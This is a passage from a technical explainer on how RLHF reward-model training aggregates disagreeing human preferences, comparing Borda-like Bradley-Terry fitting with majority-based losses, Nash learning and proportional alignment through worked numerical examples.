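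For the second step, define a function that gives the predicted wins of a response with score t against the whole list:

$$f(t) = \sum_{y} \sigma\big(t-r(y)\big)$$

This sum includes each response's comparison with itself, which adds one half. So f(r(x)) equals the observed wins of x plus one half. The function f is the same for all responses and always increases with t, because a higher score raises the predicted chance of winning every comparison. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score.

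The penalty sometimes has no minimum. For example, if everyone prefers x to every other response, raising the score of x always reduces the penalty further. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a small term, (λ/2)·r(x)², to the penalty for each response x. This adds λt to f(t), and the sum still increases with t, so the responses remain in Borda order.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and observed wins to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula generated the choices. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to people who disagree.

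### Fitting the painkiller panel

Across the 100 annotators in the painkiller example, A averages 1.10 wins, B 1.30 and C 0.60. With B's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about −0.28 for A and −0.99 for C.

| Pair | Share of annotators who chose the first | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 43% |
| A over C | 55% | 67% |
| B over C | 85% | 73% |

Every prediction is wrong by 12 percentage points, but each response's total is right. For A, 43% and 67% add up to 110%, as do 55% and 55%. The errors form a cycle, since annotators chose A over B, B over C and C over A 12 points more often than the model predicts. This is nearly the same pattern as the cyclic part of the margins in Zwicker's decomposition, which Kemeny's rule uses but the Borda count does not.

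The model ranks A below B, though A is the first choice of 55 annotators and the Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which two people prefer red to green to blue and three prefer blue to red to green. Red has 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so training favours red, although three of the five people like blue best. *Jackpot!* calls this counterintuitive. The result is less counterintuitive to someone who wants a compromise, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support. They also report the usual criticism, that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Like the Borda count, the fitted model is also vulnerable to annotators misreporting their preferences.

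### What a gap between fitted scores means

B's lead of 0.28 over A reflects how each response did against the whole list, including C. A won the direct vote between the two, and if the developer had compared only A with B, the same annotators would have given A a lead of 0.20. B's lead also doesn't measure strength of preference. When a single person wavers between two responses, a score gap may indicate how strongly she prefers one of them, but no annotator in the example wavers.

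The gap between fitted scores doesn't measure average strength of preference either. C has the lowest fitted score but the highest average utility. If the 15 annotators who need C preferred it only mildly, C would have the lowest average utility, but the fitted scores would stay the same. Dividing everyone's utilities by ten would also leave the fitted scores unchanged.

When two responses differ in a trivial way that everyone notices, such as a spelling mistake, only the penalty on large scores keeps the gap between their scores from growing without limit. The size of the fitted gap then depends partly on how large a penalty the developer chose.

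### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the fitted order is the order of average utility. Write each person's utility for a response as the average plus a personal deviation:

$$u_i(x) = \bar{u}(x) + \varepsilon_i(x)$$

The condition is that the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. A further technical requirement is that even a small difference in average utility changes some people's choices. Normal and uniform distributions both satisfy this requirement.

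A person prefers x to y when the difference in averages exceeds the difference in her deviations. The deviations have the same distribution for every pair, so the share of people who prefer x to y depends only on the difference in averages, and it is more than half when x has the higher average. A response with a higher average than another therefore beats it by majority and does at least as well against each of the remaining responses, so its Borda score must be higher.

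The painkiller panel violates the condition. Fifteen annotators get .495 more than the average from C, and everyone else gets somewhat less than the average. The same 15 get .395 less than the average from A. The distributions of the deviations have different shapes, and the deviations are not independent, because someone who gets unusually little from A gets unusually much from C. This will happen whenever a response matters a lot to a few people and little to the rest. The condition is more plausible for deviations that come from hurried or careless judgement, though even then some responses are harder to judge than others.

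Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the order of the responses. Suppose x is worth 0.10 more than y on average, the deviations are normal with a standard deviation of 0.10, and there are no other responses. About 76% of people prefer x, and the fitted gap is about 1.15. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.20, only 64% prefer x and the gap falls to 0.57, though x is still worth 0.10 more on average. At best, a fitted gap measures the average difference relative to how much people vary.

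### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot for which the order of the responses itself comes out wrong. Most of its users are well-off students, and its developer trains it on users' choices between responses, some of which mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the students are high-income and lose .02 of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% are low-income and gain .60. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by .104. But 80% of the students choose the response without it, so the fitted reward for that response is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The difference would be the same if the low-income students gained only .02, in which case leaving out the grant would be right.

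With only two responses, the Borda count and majority rule agree, so this error isn't specific to the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can fail to find the order of average utility even when a majority agrees with that order on every pair. This happens in the painkiller panel if the 15 annotators prefer C only mildly and the 55 who like A best value A at .60 instead of .50. The average utilities are then .51 for A, .465 for B and .43 for C. A majority agrees with that order on every pair, but the fit still puts B first because the rankings haven't changed.

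They also tested the theory by fitting scores to simulated choices between options numbered from 0 to 1. Below .8, an option's number was its utility for everyone. From .8 up, half the people valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its number was still its average utility. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. The two differ a lot here, because an option just below .8 wins about 90% of its comparisons, while the option at 1, which has the highest average utility, wins only 55%.

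Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A reward model isn't given the standard each annotator applied, so it pools the two kinds of judgement as if they came from people who disagree. The models scored a safe and a harmful response to each of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher for 52% of prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. Pooling therefore affects behaviour that developers care about, but the test doesn't show that the Borda count is responsible, since most ways of combining the two standards would probably give a result between 4% and 52%.

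### When developers sample pairs unevenly

Developers rarely compare every pair equally often. They usually generate responses with a language model, which produces some kinds more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the developer draws both responses in each comparison from the same distribution. A response's Borda score is then its chance of beating a response drawn from that distribution, so results against common responses count for more.

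This can change the winner even if no annotator changes her mind. In the painkiller panel, B leads because it beats C 85–15. B comes first if C makes up a third of the responses, but A comes first if C makes up less than one seventh, because the comparisons with C no longer outweigh A's majority over B. Adding a near-copy of an option can change the Borda winner through the same kind of dependence on the list of options, but here the developer only has to change how often the model produces a response.

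The theorem fails if annotators compare some pairs more often than the two responses' own frequencies would imply. The fit still matches each response's predicted wins to its observed wins, weighted by how often annotators compared each pair. But the mix of opponents now differs between responses, so no single function f puts them in order. A response compared only with bad ones can win nearly every time and still deserve a low score.

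Suppose 80% of the comparisons in the painkiller panel are between A and B, and the other two pairs get 10% each. The fit then puts A about 0.12 ahead of B, whereas equal sampling put A 0.28 behind. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) explains the direction of this change for pairs where opinion is close to evenly split. In that case, the fitted gaps approximate a least-squares fit to the log odds of people's choices, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. If the log odds are inconsistent around a cycle, most of the error falls on the pairs that annotators compared least.

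### When responses share features

A real reward model cannot set each response's score independently. It computes scores from features of the text, so changing the weight on one feature changes the scores of many responses at once. As a result, the fitted order can differ from the Borda order and violate properties that the Borda count always satisfies.

When each response has its own free score, the fit ranks x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y. Unanimous preference means that x beats every third response at least as often as y does and wins all their direct comparisons, so its Borda score is higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee no longer holds in general when scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It also proves that the fit can then fail to return a ranking that a majority supports on every pair,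 even when some choice of weights would produce it. Both results hold for the Bradley-Terry penalty and a wide class of other convex penalties.

The proof uses six responses. Three, here called P, Q and S, have clearly different features, and the other three, P*, Q* and S*, are their near-copies. In the table, ε is a very small positive number. The last column shows the approximate scores when 60% of annotators rank the responses P, P*, Q, Q*, S*, S and the other 40% rank them S*, S, Q*, Q, P*, P.

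| Response | First feature | Second feature | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | .54 |
| P* | 2 − ε | 1 | .54 − .27ε |
| Q | 1 | 1 | .27 |
| Q* | 1 − ε | 1 | .27 − .27ε |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S* | −ε | ε/2 | −.27ε |

Every annotator prefers S* to S, but S gets the higher fitted score. The comparisons among P, Q and S (and between their copies) dominate the penalty, because changing the weights changes those score gaps a lot. Fitting them well requires the gap between P and Q to equal the gap between Q and S, which means a weight of about .27 on the first feature and almost none on the second. To put S* above S, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. That would reduce the penalty for that pair very slightly and raise it for many others.

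The 60% could all have weights of 1 and 4 on the two features, and the 40% could all have weights of −1 and 0. The model can therefore represent either group's ranking, but it returns neither. The 60% are also a majority on every pair, so the same example shows both failures.

This is a weak reason to expect serious errors in practice. The fit misorders two nearly identical responses, so the mistake matters little to the annotators unless they care enormously about one of the features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that three responses alone wouldn't be enough for the failure. Unless their features lie on a straight line, there are weights that produce any given score gaps between them, so the fit has the same freedom as before. But a limit on the size of the weights can bring the problem back, even with one annotator and three responses. The fit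 then favors comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features, and it may misorder the other pairs.

Most reward models also learn their features during training, whereas Ge and colleagues treat them as fixed. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure of unanimity to richer models. Dong and colleagues prove that training the features and scores together is not guaranteed to find the representation with the lowest total error. So making a model more flexible doesn't guarantee that it restores the Borda order, although a model that can tell every response apart and score each one independently would.

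### When the model stays close to a reference

The last stage of RLHF ideally makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Training therefore multiplies the probability of responses with higher Borda scores by a larger factor, but those responses don't necessarily become the most common.

Suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and the developer uses the scores from the equally sampled panel.

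| Response | Fitted score | Reference model | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.28 | 60% | 62% | 15% |
| B | 0 | 20% | 28% | 85% |
| C | −0.99 | 20% | 10% | less than 0.01% |

With β at 1, B gains the most relative to its starting share, but A remains the most common response. With β at 0.1, B becomes dominant and C almost disappears. The 15 annotators who need C would notice the difference, even though the scores rank the responses in the same order in both cases.

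This stage uses the size of the gaps as well as their order. B's lead over A doesn't measure how much anyone prefers B, so there is no particular reason to expect it to move the right amount of probability. A developer who picks β by looking at the resulting model can correct the overall scale of the gaps but not their relative sizes.

DPO trains no separate reward model, but its ratios π(x)/π_ref(x) also follow the Borda order, given equal sampling, unlimited data and a language model flexible enough to give each response any probability.

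### When one annotator judges each pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why standard training works so well even if it doesn't respect majorities. The explanation is based on how developers collect data. It assumes that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, though different annotators may judge different pairs. Every entry in the pairwise matrix is then 0 or 1.

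Under this assumption, a response's Borda score is the number of other responses it beats. A response that beats all the others has a higher score than any of them, so the fit puts it first. If the recorded choices form a complete ranking, the fit returns that ranking. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard training ranks the Condorcet winner first and follows pairwise majorities whenever those majorities contain no cycles.

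They argue that real data meet the assumption because getting a second opinion on every pair would double the cost of annotation. They also consider a simpler explanation, that developers compare only two responses per prompt and so never encounter a cycle. They reject it for the most advanced models because OpenAI's contractors ranked enough responses to each prompt for cycles to occur if people's choices are inconsistent.

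This argument runs into trouble when only one person judges each pair, because the recorded "majority" is then just that person's choice. Suppose the developer draws three annotators at random from the painkiller panel and asks each about a different pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability .55 × .55, or about 30%. B wins both with probability .45 × .85, or about 38%. C wins both about 7% of the time, and the choices form a cycle the remaining 25%. So the recorded Condorcet winner is more often B than A, although A is the Condorcet winner in the population. The fit accurately reflects the recorded choices, but those choices often differ from what most people want.

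If a single annotator ranks all three responses instead, as OpenAI's contractors did, the recorded winner is her favourite, which is A 55% of the time, B 30% and C 15%. Following this "majority" means letting one randomly chosen person decide for each prompt.

A reward model is also trained on many prompts at once. If it is trained on a thousand similar questions about painkillers, with one opinion on each pair per question, and scores the corresponding responses alike, the opinions together reproduce the original 55–45 and 85–15 splits. The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues then applies again, and B ranks first. The result of Xiao and colleagues therefore holds for prompts that the model scores independently of each other, where reward models would be least useful.

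The result has limits. If one annotator prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the fit gives all three the same score, although every recorded comparison of x and y favours x. Xiao and colleagues point out that no rule can satisfy unanimity in such a case. They also call the agreement with majorities largely incidental, because it depends on developers paying for only one opinion on each pair. MultiPref has four opinions on each pair, so it does not meet this condition. Training on all four gives Borda-style pooling unless the developer first replaces them with a single majority label.

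## Training objectives that follow majorities instead of Borda scores

Standard reward-model training ranks responses by Borda score because of the penalty it minimises. A developer who wants majorities to decide can either change the penalty or drop scores and train the language model to win pairwise votes against other models. Either change amounts to a new voting rule, which moves A, the Condorcet winner, ahead of B in the painkiller panel.

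The simplest change is to keep the Bradley-Terry penalty and edit the data. If several annotators judge each pair, the developer can record only the majority's choice. A then wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none. If all pairs are sampled equally, each response has its own adjustable score and large scores are slightly penalized, the fit ranks responses by total wins, so it now returns A-B-C. This is the Copeland ranking, which counts the majorities a response wins and ignores their size. However, the developer has to pay for several opinions on every pair.

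### A penalty that counts reversed judgements

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses that approximate majority-based rules while learning from one judgement at a time. Their soft Kemeny loss for a single comparison is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how wide a gap counts as decisive. The loss is close to 0 if the chosen response leads by several times τ, and close to 1 if it trails by as much. As τ shrinks towards zero, the loss becomes a count of reversed judgements, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises.

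For the painkiller panel, the losses add up to

$$105 + 10\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{r(B)-r(A)}{\tau}\right) + 10\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{r(C)-r(A)}{\tau}\right) + 70\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{r(C)-r(B)}{\tau}\right)$$

The 105 is the number of judgements that any ranking has to reverse. When the gaps are wide relative to τ, each of the other terms is close to either 0 or its full weight. The loss is then close to 105 for A-B-C and 115 for B-A-C, which are their totals under Kemeny's rule.

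The Bradley-Terry penalty has no upper limit, so a comparison that the model gets wrong by 10 points adds about 10 to the loss. Under the soft Kemeny loss, no comparison adds more than 1. The table shows how hard one comparison pushes the two scores apart (the size of the gradient) when τ is 1.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Bradley-Terry | Soft Kemeny |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |
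| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |

An and colleagues point out that the soft Kemeny push fades once a pair is safely in the right order and never points in the wrong direction. But it also fades when a pair is far in the wrong order. If the panel's majority prefers A but a reward model starts with B 10 points above it, the push is less than one five-thousandth as strong as it would be at a tie, and training could stall. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no loss is likely to make it easy in every case. The proofs in *Differential Voting* concern the lowest point of the loss and don't show that training will reach it.

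The temperature also affects which rule the loss follows. While the score gaps are small compared with τ, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and the total loss falls in proportion to 20·r(A) + 60·r(B) − 80·r(C). These weights are the responses' summed head-count margins, which follow the Borda order. If the scores start equal, the first training step therefore raises B's score three times as much as A's. If the developer stops early or heavily penalises large scores, B can keep the highest score. The loss approximates Kemeny's rule only if the gaps can grow well beyond τ.

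Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, had already used the same loss to rank AI agents and game players. They kept scores between fixed limits, so a Condorcet winner always gets the highest possible score, because every loss term that involves it falls as its score rises. Across 865 sets of rankings from the PrefLib archive, the resulting rankings differed from the Kemeny ranking on between 0 and 4.3% of pairs on average. On 31,049 games of Diplomacy with 52,958 human players, the method came closer to the best ranking of held-out games than the alternatives they tried.

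### The soft Copeland loss

An and colleagues designed a second loss to imitate Copeland's rule. If Δ is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\tanh\!\Big[\kappa\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

When κ is large, the first term drops from almost 1 to almost −1 as the chosen response's score passes the other's, so its gradient is near zero unless the two scores are close. The second term stops the gaps between scores from growing without limit.

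An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, minimising the loss puts the majority's choice ahead. But with more than two responses, the loss doesn't reproduce Copeland's rule. Opposite judgements of a pair cancel out, so the total loss weights each pair by its head-count margin. When κ is large and λ is small, minimising the total loss means choosing the ranking that contradicts the smallest total margin, which is Kemeny's rule again. In Condorcet's crime example, Copeland's rule declares a three-way tie, but this loss would rank prison first, training second and police third, as Kemeny's rule does.

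*Differential Voting* has a theorem that connects the loss to Copeland scores, but it uses the reward model's scores instead of the annotators' majorities. It counts how many other responses each response outscores in the model, and ranking by that count always gives the same order as ranking by the scores themselves. The painkiller panel has no cycle, so a well-fitted model returns A-B-C under either loss.

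An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated choices between 5, 7 or 9 options, with one free score per option and no language model. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner except when options were nearly tied. When the simulation mixed groups with different utilities, soft Kemeny always put the Condorcet winner first, while Bradley-Terry often failed to. Oddly, Bradley-Terry stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when all the choices came from one consistent set of utilities. The Borda and Kemeny rankings should agree in that case, as long as better options win more votes, so the cause may be how the experiment fitted the scores.

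### Leximax Copeland and unanimity

A reward model that computes scores from shared features cannot produce every ranking, so it may be unable to produce the one that a voting rule selects. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for this situation, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in these rankings, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score in first place. It then fills each remaining place in the same way. Each step requires checking whether any weights satisfy a list of inequalities, which a computer can do quickly.

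Ge and colleagues prove that the rule returns the majority's ranking whenever the features allow it. It also puts first any response that more than half of the annotators rank first. For the painkiller panel, it returns A-B-C if the features allow all six rankings. In the six-response example, where everyone prefers S* to S but Bradley-Terry training scores S higher, the rule ranks S* above S. It returns the ranking of the 60% majority and ignores the nearly opposite ranking of the other 40%. However, the rule can give inconsistent results when groups are combined. In one example, it produces the same ranking for a group of five annotators and a group of three, with response a first, but puts b first for the combined group.

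Unanimity, which means ranking one response above another whenever every annotator prefers it, has to be a separate requirement. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, no rule that uses only the directions of majorities can guarantee it. In their example, one response beats each of eight others by majority. But it has a little of every feature, while each rival is extreme in one, so no weights can rank it first and the rule must put some rival above it. Whichever rival that is, five annotators could have rankings that produce the same majorities and still all prefer the majority winner to that rival.

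Kemeny's rule can also violate unanimity when it is limited to rankings that the features allow. Another of their examples has six annotators and 20 responses, divided into one pair and six sets of three. All six annotators agree on the order of the pair. In each set of three, five annotators agree and one has the reverse order. The features don't allow any ranking that follows the majority in all seven sets. Reversing the pair adds 6 reversed judgements, while reversing any other set adds 12, so Kemeny's rule reverses the pair that all six annotators agree on.

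A table in *Differential Voting* lists Bradley-Terry training, majority-based rules and the restricted version of Kemeny's rule as respecting unanimity. This appears to contradict the proofs by Ge and colleagues that all three can violate it. Whether these methods respect unanimity depends on the reward model.

| Rule | Free score for each response | Scores are weighted sums of fixed features |
|---|---|---|
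| Bradley-Terry | Respects unanimity | Can violate it |
| Copeland | Respects unanimity | Can violate it |
| Kemeny | Respects unanimity | Can violate it |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | Respects unanimity | Respects unanimity |

An and colleagues justify the table's entry for Bradley-Terry by pointing out that Bradley-Terry is similar to the Borda count. The Borda count respects unanimity when each response has its own score, as in their experiments. But they present the table as covering linear reward models, and three of these entries are wrong for those models.

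The table also contradicts itself. According to the table, the soft Kemeny loss always selects a Condorcet winner but may not select a response that a majority ranks first, even though any such response is a Condorcet winner. The mistake probably comes from confusing the requirement to select a majority's first choice with Ge and colleagues' weaker majority condition, which applies only when the features can reproduce the majority's whole ranking. Restricted Kemeny meets the weaker condition but can fail to put a majority's favourite first.

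### A game between two language models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a person prefers one to the other. Because it judges pairs, it can represent a cycle, which scores cannot. A policy is a language model considered as a set of probabilities for its responses. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. Training seeks the policy that solves

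$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is a policy that no other policy beats on average, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of a contest in which two policies compete for votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this policy is a maximal lottery, the same lottery over responses that solves the voting problem. The proof assumes that people who are indifferent choose at random.

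Since A is the Condorcet winner of the painkiller panel, the Nash policy there always answers with A.

Direct Nash Optimization, one of several algorithms for finding such a policy, shows why the result differs from a Borda ranking. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe its idealised form. In each round, a response's reward is its chance of beating a response drawn from the current policy. The algorithm multiplies the response's probability by exp(reward/η), where η controls the size of the step, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With η at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the painkiller panel gives:

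| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 32% | 62% | 6% |
| 2 | 40% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | less than 0.1% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | almost 0% |

The first update follows the Borda order because each response faces all three equally often. B gains the most because it beats C 85–15. Those wins nearly eliminate C, and once C makes up less than a seventh of the opponents, A is more likely to win than B. Standard training fits scores to a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't adjust this way.

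With so many possible texts, probably no single response beats every other. *Jackpot!* argues that majorities still provide guidance through the Smith set, the smallest set of responses in which each member beats everything outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a group of good summaries that people rank differently. A maximal lottery draws only from the Smith set.

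### Experiments with language models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tested the method on summarising online posts, using T5X-XL, a model with about 3 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons, the preference model's best accuracy was about 78%, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. Being able to represent cycles therefore made at most a small difference to predicting people's choices.

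*Jackpot!* tests the voting rule more directly, by asking Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to name a favourite colour. Each experiment used 2,048 preference comparisons from a simulated population. In the first, the population was divided like the five people in the earlier colour example, where blue has a majority but red has the highest Borda score. Standard RLHF gave red a probability close to 1, while the Nash-type method gave blue a probability close to 1. When green was removed, RLHF also chose blue. When preferences formed a cycle, RLHF chose green, although it was no better than the others, and the Nash-type method named each colour about a third of the time.

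These results match the theory, but the task was very easy. The model had only three words to choose from, and the algorithm took its vote shares from a tally of the dataset, so it didn't have to learn a preference model. Blue was also the Condorcet winner with or without green, so the experiment doesn't show that irrelevant options never affect a maximal lottery. In the crime example, an irrelevant option does affect it.

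Tsai and colleagues trained larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization. Over three rounds, Llama's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. In the main runs, GPT-4o rated the responses, supplied model answers and judged the final comparison, and no human population took part. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once. The practical version also gives each response a single rating, so the resulting preferences cannot form a cycle, and they acknowledge that it does not have the guarantees of the idealised algorithm. The gains are evidence that the training procedure can improve a model, but not that it follows human majorities.

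The largest model trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, which is smaller than a full-size language model. The work on leximax Copeland is purely theoretical.

### Sharing responses in proportion to support

Majority rule always picks a response that 51% of people rank first, even if the other 49% all prefer another. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes population-proportional alignment. If a share w of people rank a response first, the policy must produce it with a probability of at least αw, where α is as close to 1 as possible. This conflicts with majority rule when a Condorcet winner exists, because the policy must still sometimes produce the favourites of small groups.

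Picking a random person and following her first choice would achieve exact proportionality, but the pairwise matrix doesn't show how many people rank each response first. It does give an upper limit, because everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival. Their share therefore can't exceed the response's smallest vote share against any rival. Kim and colleagues set each response's probability in proportion to this limit.

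For the painkiller panel, the limits are .55 for A, .45 for B and .15 for C, which add up to 1.15, so the policy gives A 48% of the time, B 39% and C 13%. The true first-choice shares are 55%, 30% and 15%, so A's and C's supporters get 87% of a proportional share. The 15 who need C could gain slightly by reporting C-A-B instead of C-B-A. This would lower B's limit to .30 and raise C's probability to 15%, the most they can achieve by misreporting.

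The method is less resistant to near-copies. Suppose the developer adds a copy of A, and half of the annotators in each group rank it just above A while the other half rank it just below. The limits for A and its copy both become .50, and those for B and C stay the same. Together, A and its copy get 62.5% of the probability, although 55% of annotators still rank one of them first.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF and Nash learning chose films that beat a random film 77.8% and 77.1% of the time, but both gave no probability to some people's favourites. The proportional policy had a win rate of only 59.9%, but it gave every favourite at least 49% of its proportional share. An adjustable parameter shifts the policy towards majority rule, raising the win rate to 77.8% and reducing the guaranteed share to 0.

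Another experiment used both methods to train Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. On questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated people, the proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the untrained model, while DPO won 86%. The worst-served group got about 9% of its proportional share under the proportional version and none under DPO. On a larger set of prompts, GPT-4.1 simulated the preferences. When groups differed over how expert a response should be, the worst-served group got 14% of its share under the proportional version and 13% under DPO. When they differed over style, it got 50% under the proportional version and 38% under DPO.

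### The case for majorities and its cost

Majority-based training depends less on which responses the developer includes. Adding D, the clumsier version of A, changes the Borda winner, but A comes first under the majority-based methods with or without D. Maximal lotteries are also independent of near-copies when majorities form a cycle, although Kemeny's rule is not. How often the developer's model generates C can decide whether A or B leads the Borda count, but it doesn't change the majority-based winner.

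Using majorities also avoids guessing how strong preferences are, which will appeal to anyone who finds the Borda count's equal gaps between ranks arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues add that when only pairwise comparisons are available, maximal lotteries are optimal for average utility in a particular worst-case sense.

But a method with a good worst-case guarantee can still do poorly in a particular population. The table assumes that the trained model always gives the top-ranked response unless the method specifies a mixture.

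| Aim of training | Result for the painkiller panel | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | B | .41 |
| Majority rule (Copeland, Kemeny or Nash learning) | A | .40 |
| Population-proportional alignment | A 48%, B 39%, C 13% | .42 |
| Highest total utility | C | .51 |

Majority rule selects A, which has the lowest average utility of the three responses. The 15 annotators who need C would never see it even if the Nash policy generated more responses, because every response would be A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that extra samples from a Nash policy do not achieve the paper's standard of alignment with all users.

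The result can also change abruptly. If 6 of the 55 annotators who rank A first came to prefer B, even if only by a barely noticeable margin, B would beat A 51–49 and the Nash policy would switch from always giving A to always giving B.

Satisfying the majority condition therefore doesn't preserve strength of preference. If the 15 annotators gave the same rankings but preferred C only mildly, A would be only slightly worse for them. Majority-based training returns A whether their preference is mild or strong, and population-proportional alignment returns the same mixture in both cases.

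## What comparisons cannot reveal and how much is lost

The Borda count, Kemeny's rule and Nash learning pool comparisons differently, but the comparisons themselves omit how much better the preferred response is. This can mislead a developer, who cannot tell whose preference is stronger when people disagree, or which improvements matter most when no model is best on every prompt. The second problem arises even if she has only one person to please.

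### Whose preference is stronger

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank responses correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. The proof needs only two responses, x and y, and two groups of equal size in which everyone values x at 0.

| | First group's utility for y | Second group's utility for y | Average utility of y | Share who choose y |
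|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

On average, y is better than x in the first population and worse in the second. Both populations produce the same comparisons, so any deterministic method must rank x and y the same way for both. Either order is wrong for one population, and a tie is wrong for both.

The problem also occurs with uneven splits. In the painkiller panel, the comparisons are the same whether the 15 annotators who rank C first need it badly or only mildly prefer it. Recording who made each comparison wouldn't help, because each annotator's full ranking is also the same in both cases.

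The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a method can still get the order right for many populations. Standard training does so if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every response, but comparisons alone cannot confirm that they do. Under this condition, two equally good responses would produce a 50–50 split, and both populations in the table produce the same split. If annotators instead reported their utilities as numbers, a reward model trained to minimise the squared error would converge on each response's average utility.

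### Which improvement matters more

Whitfill and Slocum proved a similar theorem for a single judge. It concerns the choice between whole models, each of which answers many prompts.

Suppose the developer is choosing between two models that behave identically except on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 to the second. Two possible judges agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they produce identical labels. But one cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers Model 2. An algorithm given only the labels must pick the same model for both judges, so it picks the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the two judges would agree on those too.

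Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with an example in which one model fixes a serious medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another gives slightly better responses to two other prompts, each worth 0.2. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is better by 99.6 in total.

All the gaps in this theorem belong to one person, so it does not involve disagreement between people or require their utilities to be comparable.

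The theorem assumes that the developer has to make trade-offs. If she could train a model that gave the best response to every prompt, the labels would be enough to identify it. But a model has limited capacity, and training usually keeps it close to where it started. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began. The average loss can therefore fall while the model gets worse on some prompts. This result doesn't show that training had to sacrifice those examples, since some of the increases may be due to noise or overfitting.

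This is the easier of the two losses to repair. A developer can read the prompts and decide that questions about drug interactions count for more than requests for a poem, but she doesn't know which annotators take a medicine that interacts with the painkiller.

### When choices do reveal strength

Both proofs assume that people always choose the response they prefer. If people make more mistakes when two responses are close in value, their choices contain some information about how strong their preferences are.

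To make this precise, put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that person i chooses x over y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to one person's utilities. The number β measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer, and is unrelated to the β that controls the penalty in RLHF. When β is 5, someone who values x at .2 more than y chooses x 73% of the time. A developer who knew β and could ask that person the same question many times, and get a fresh judgement each time, could calculate the gap of .2 from the 73%.

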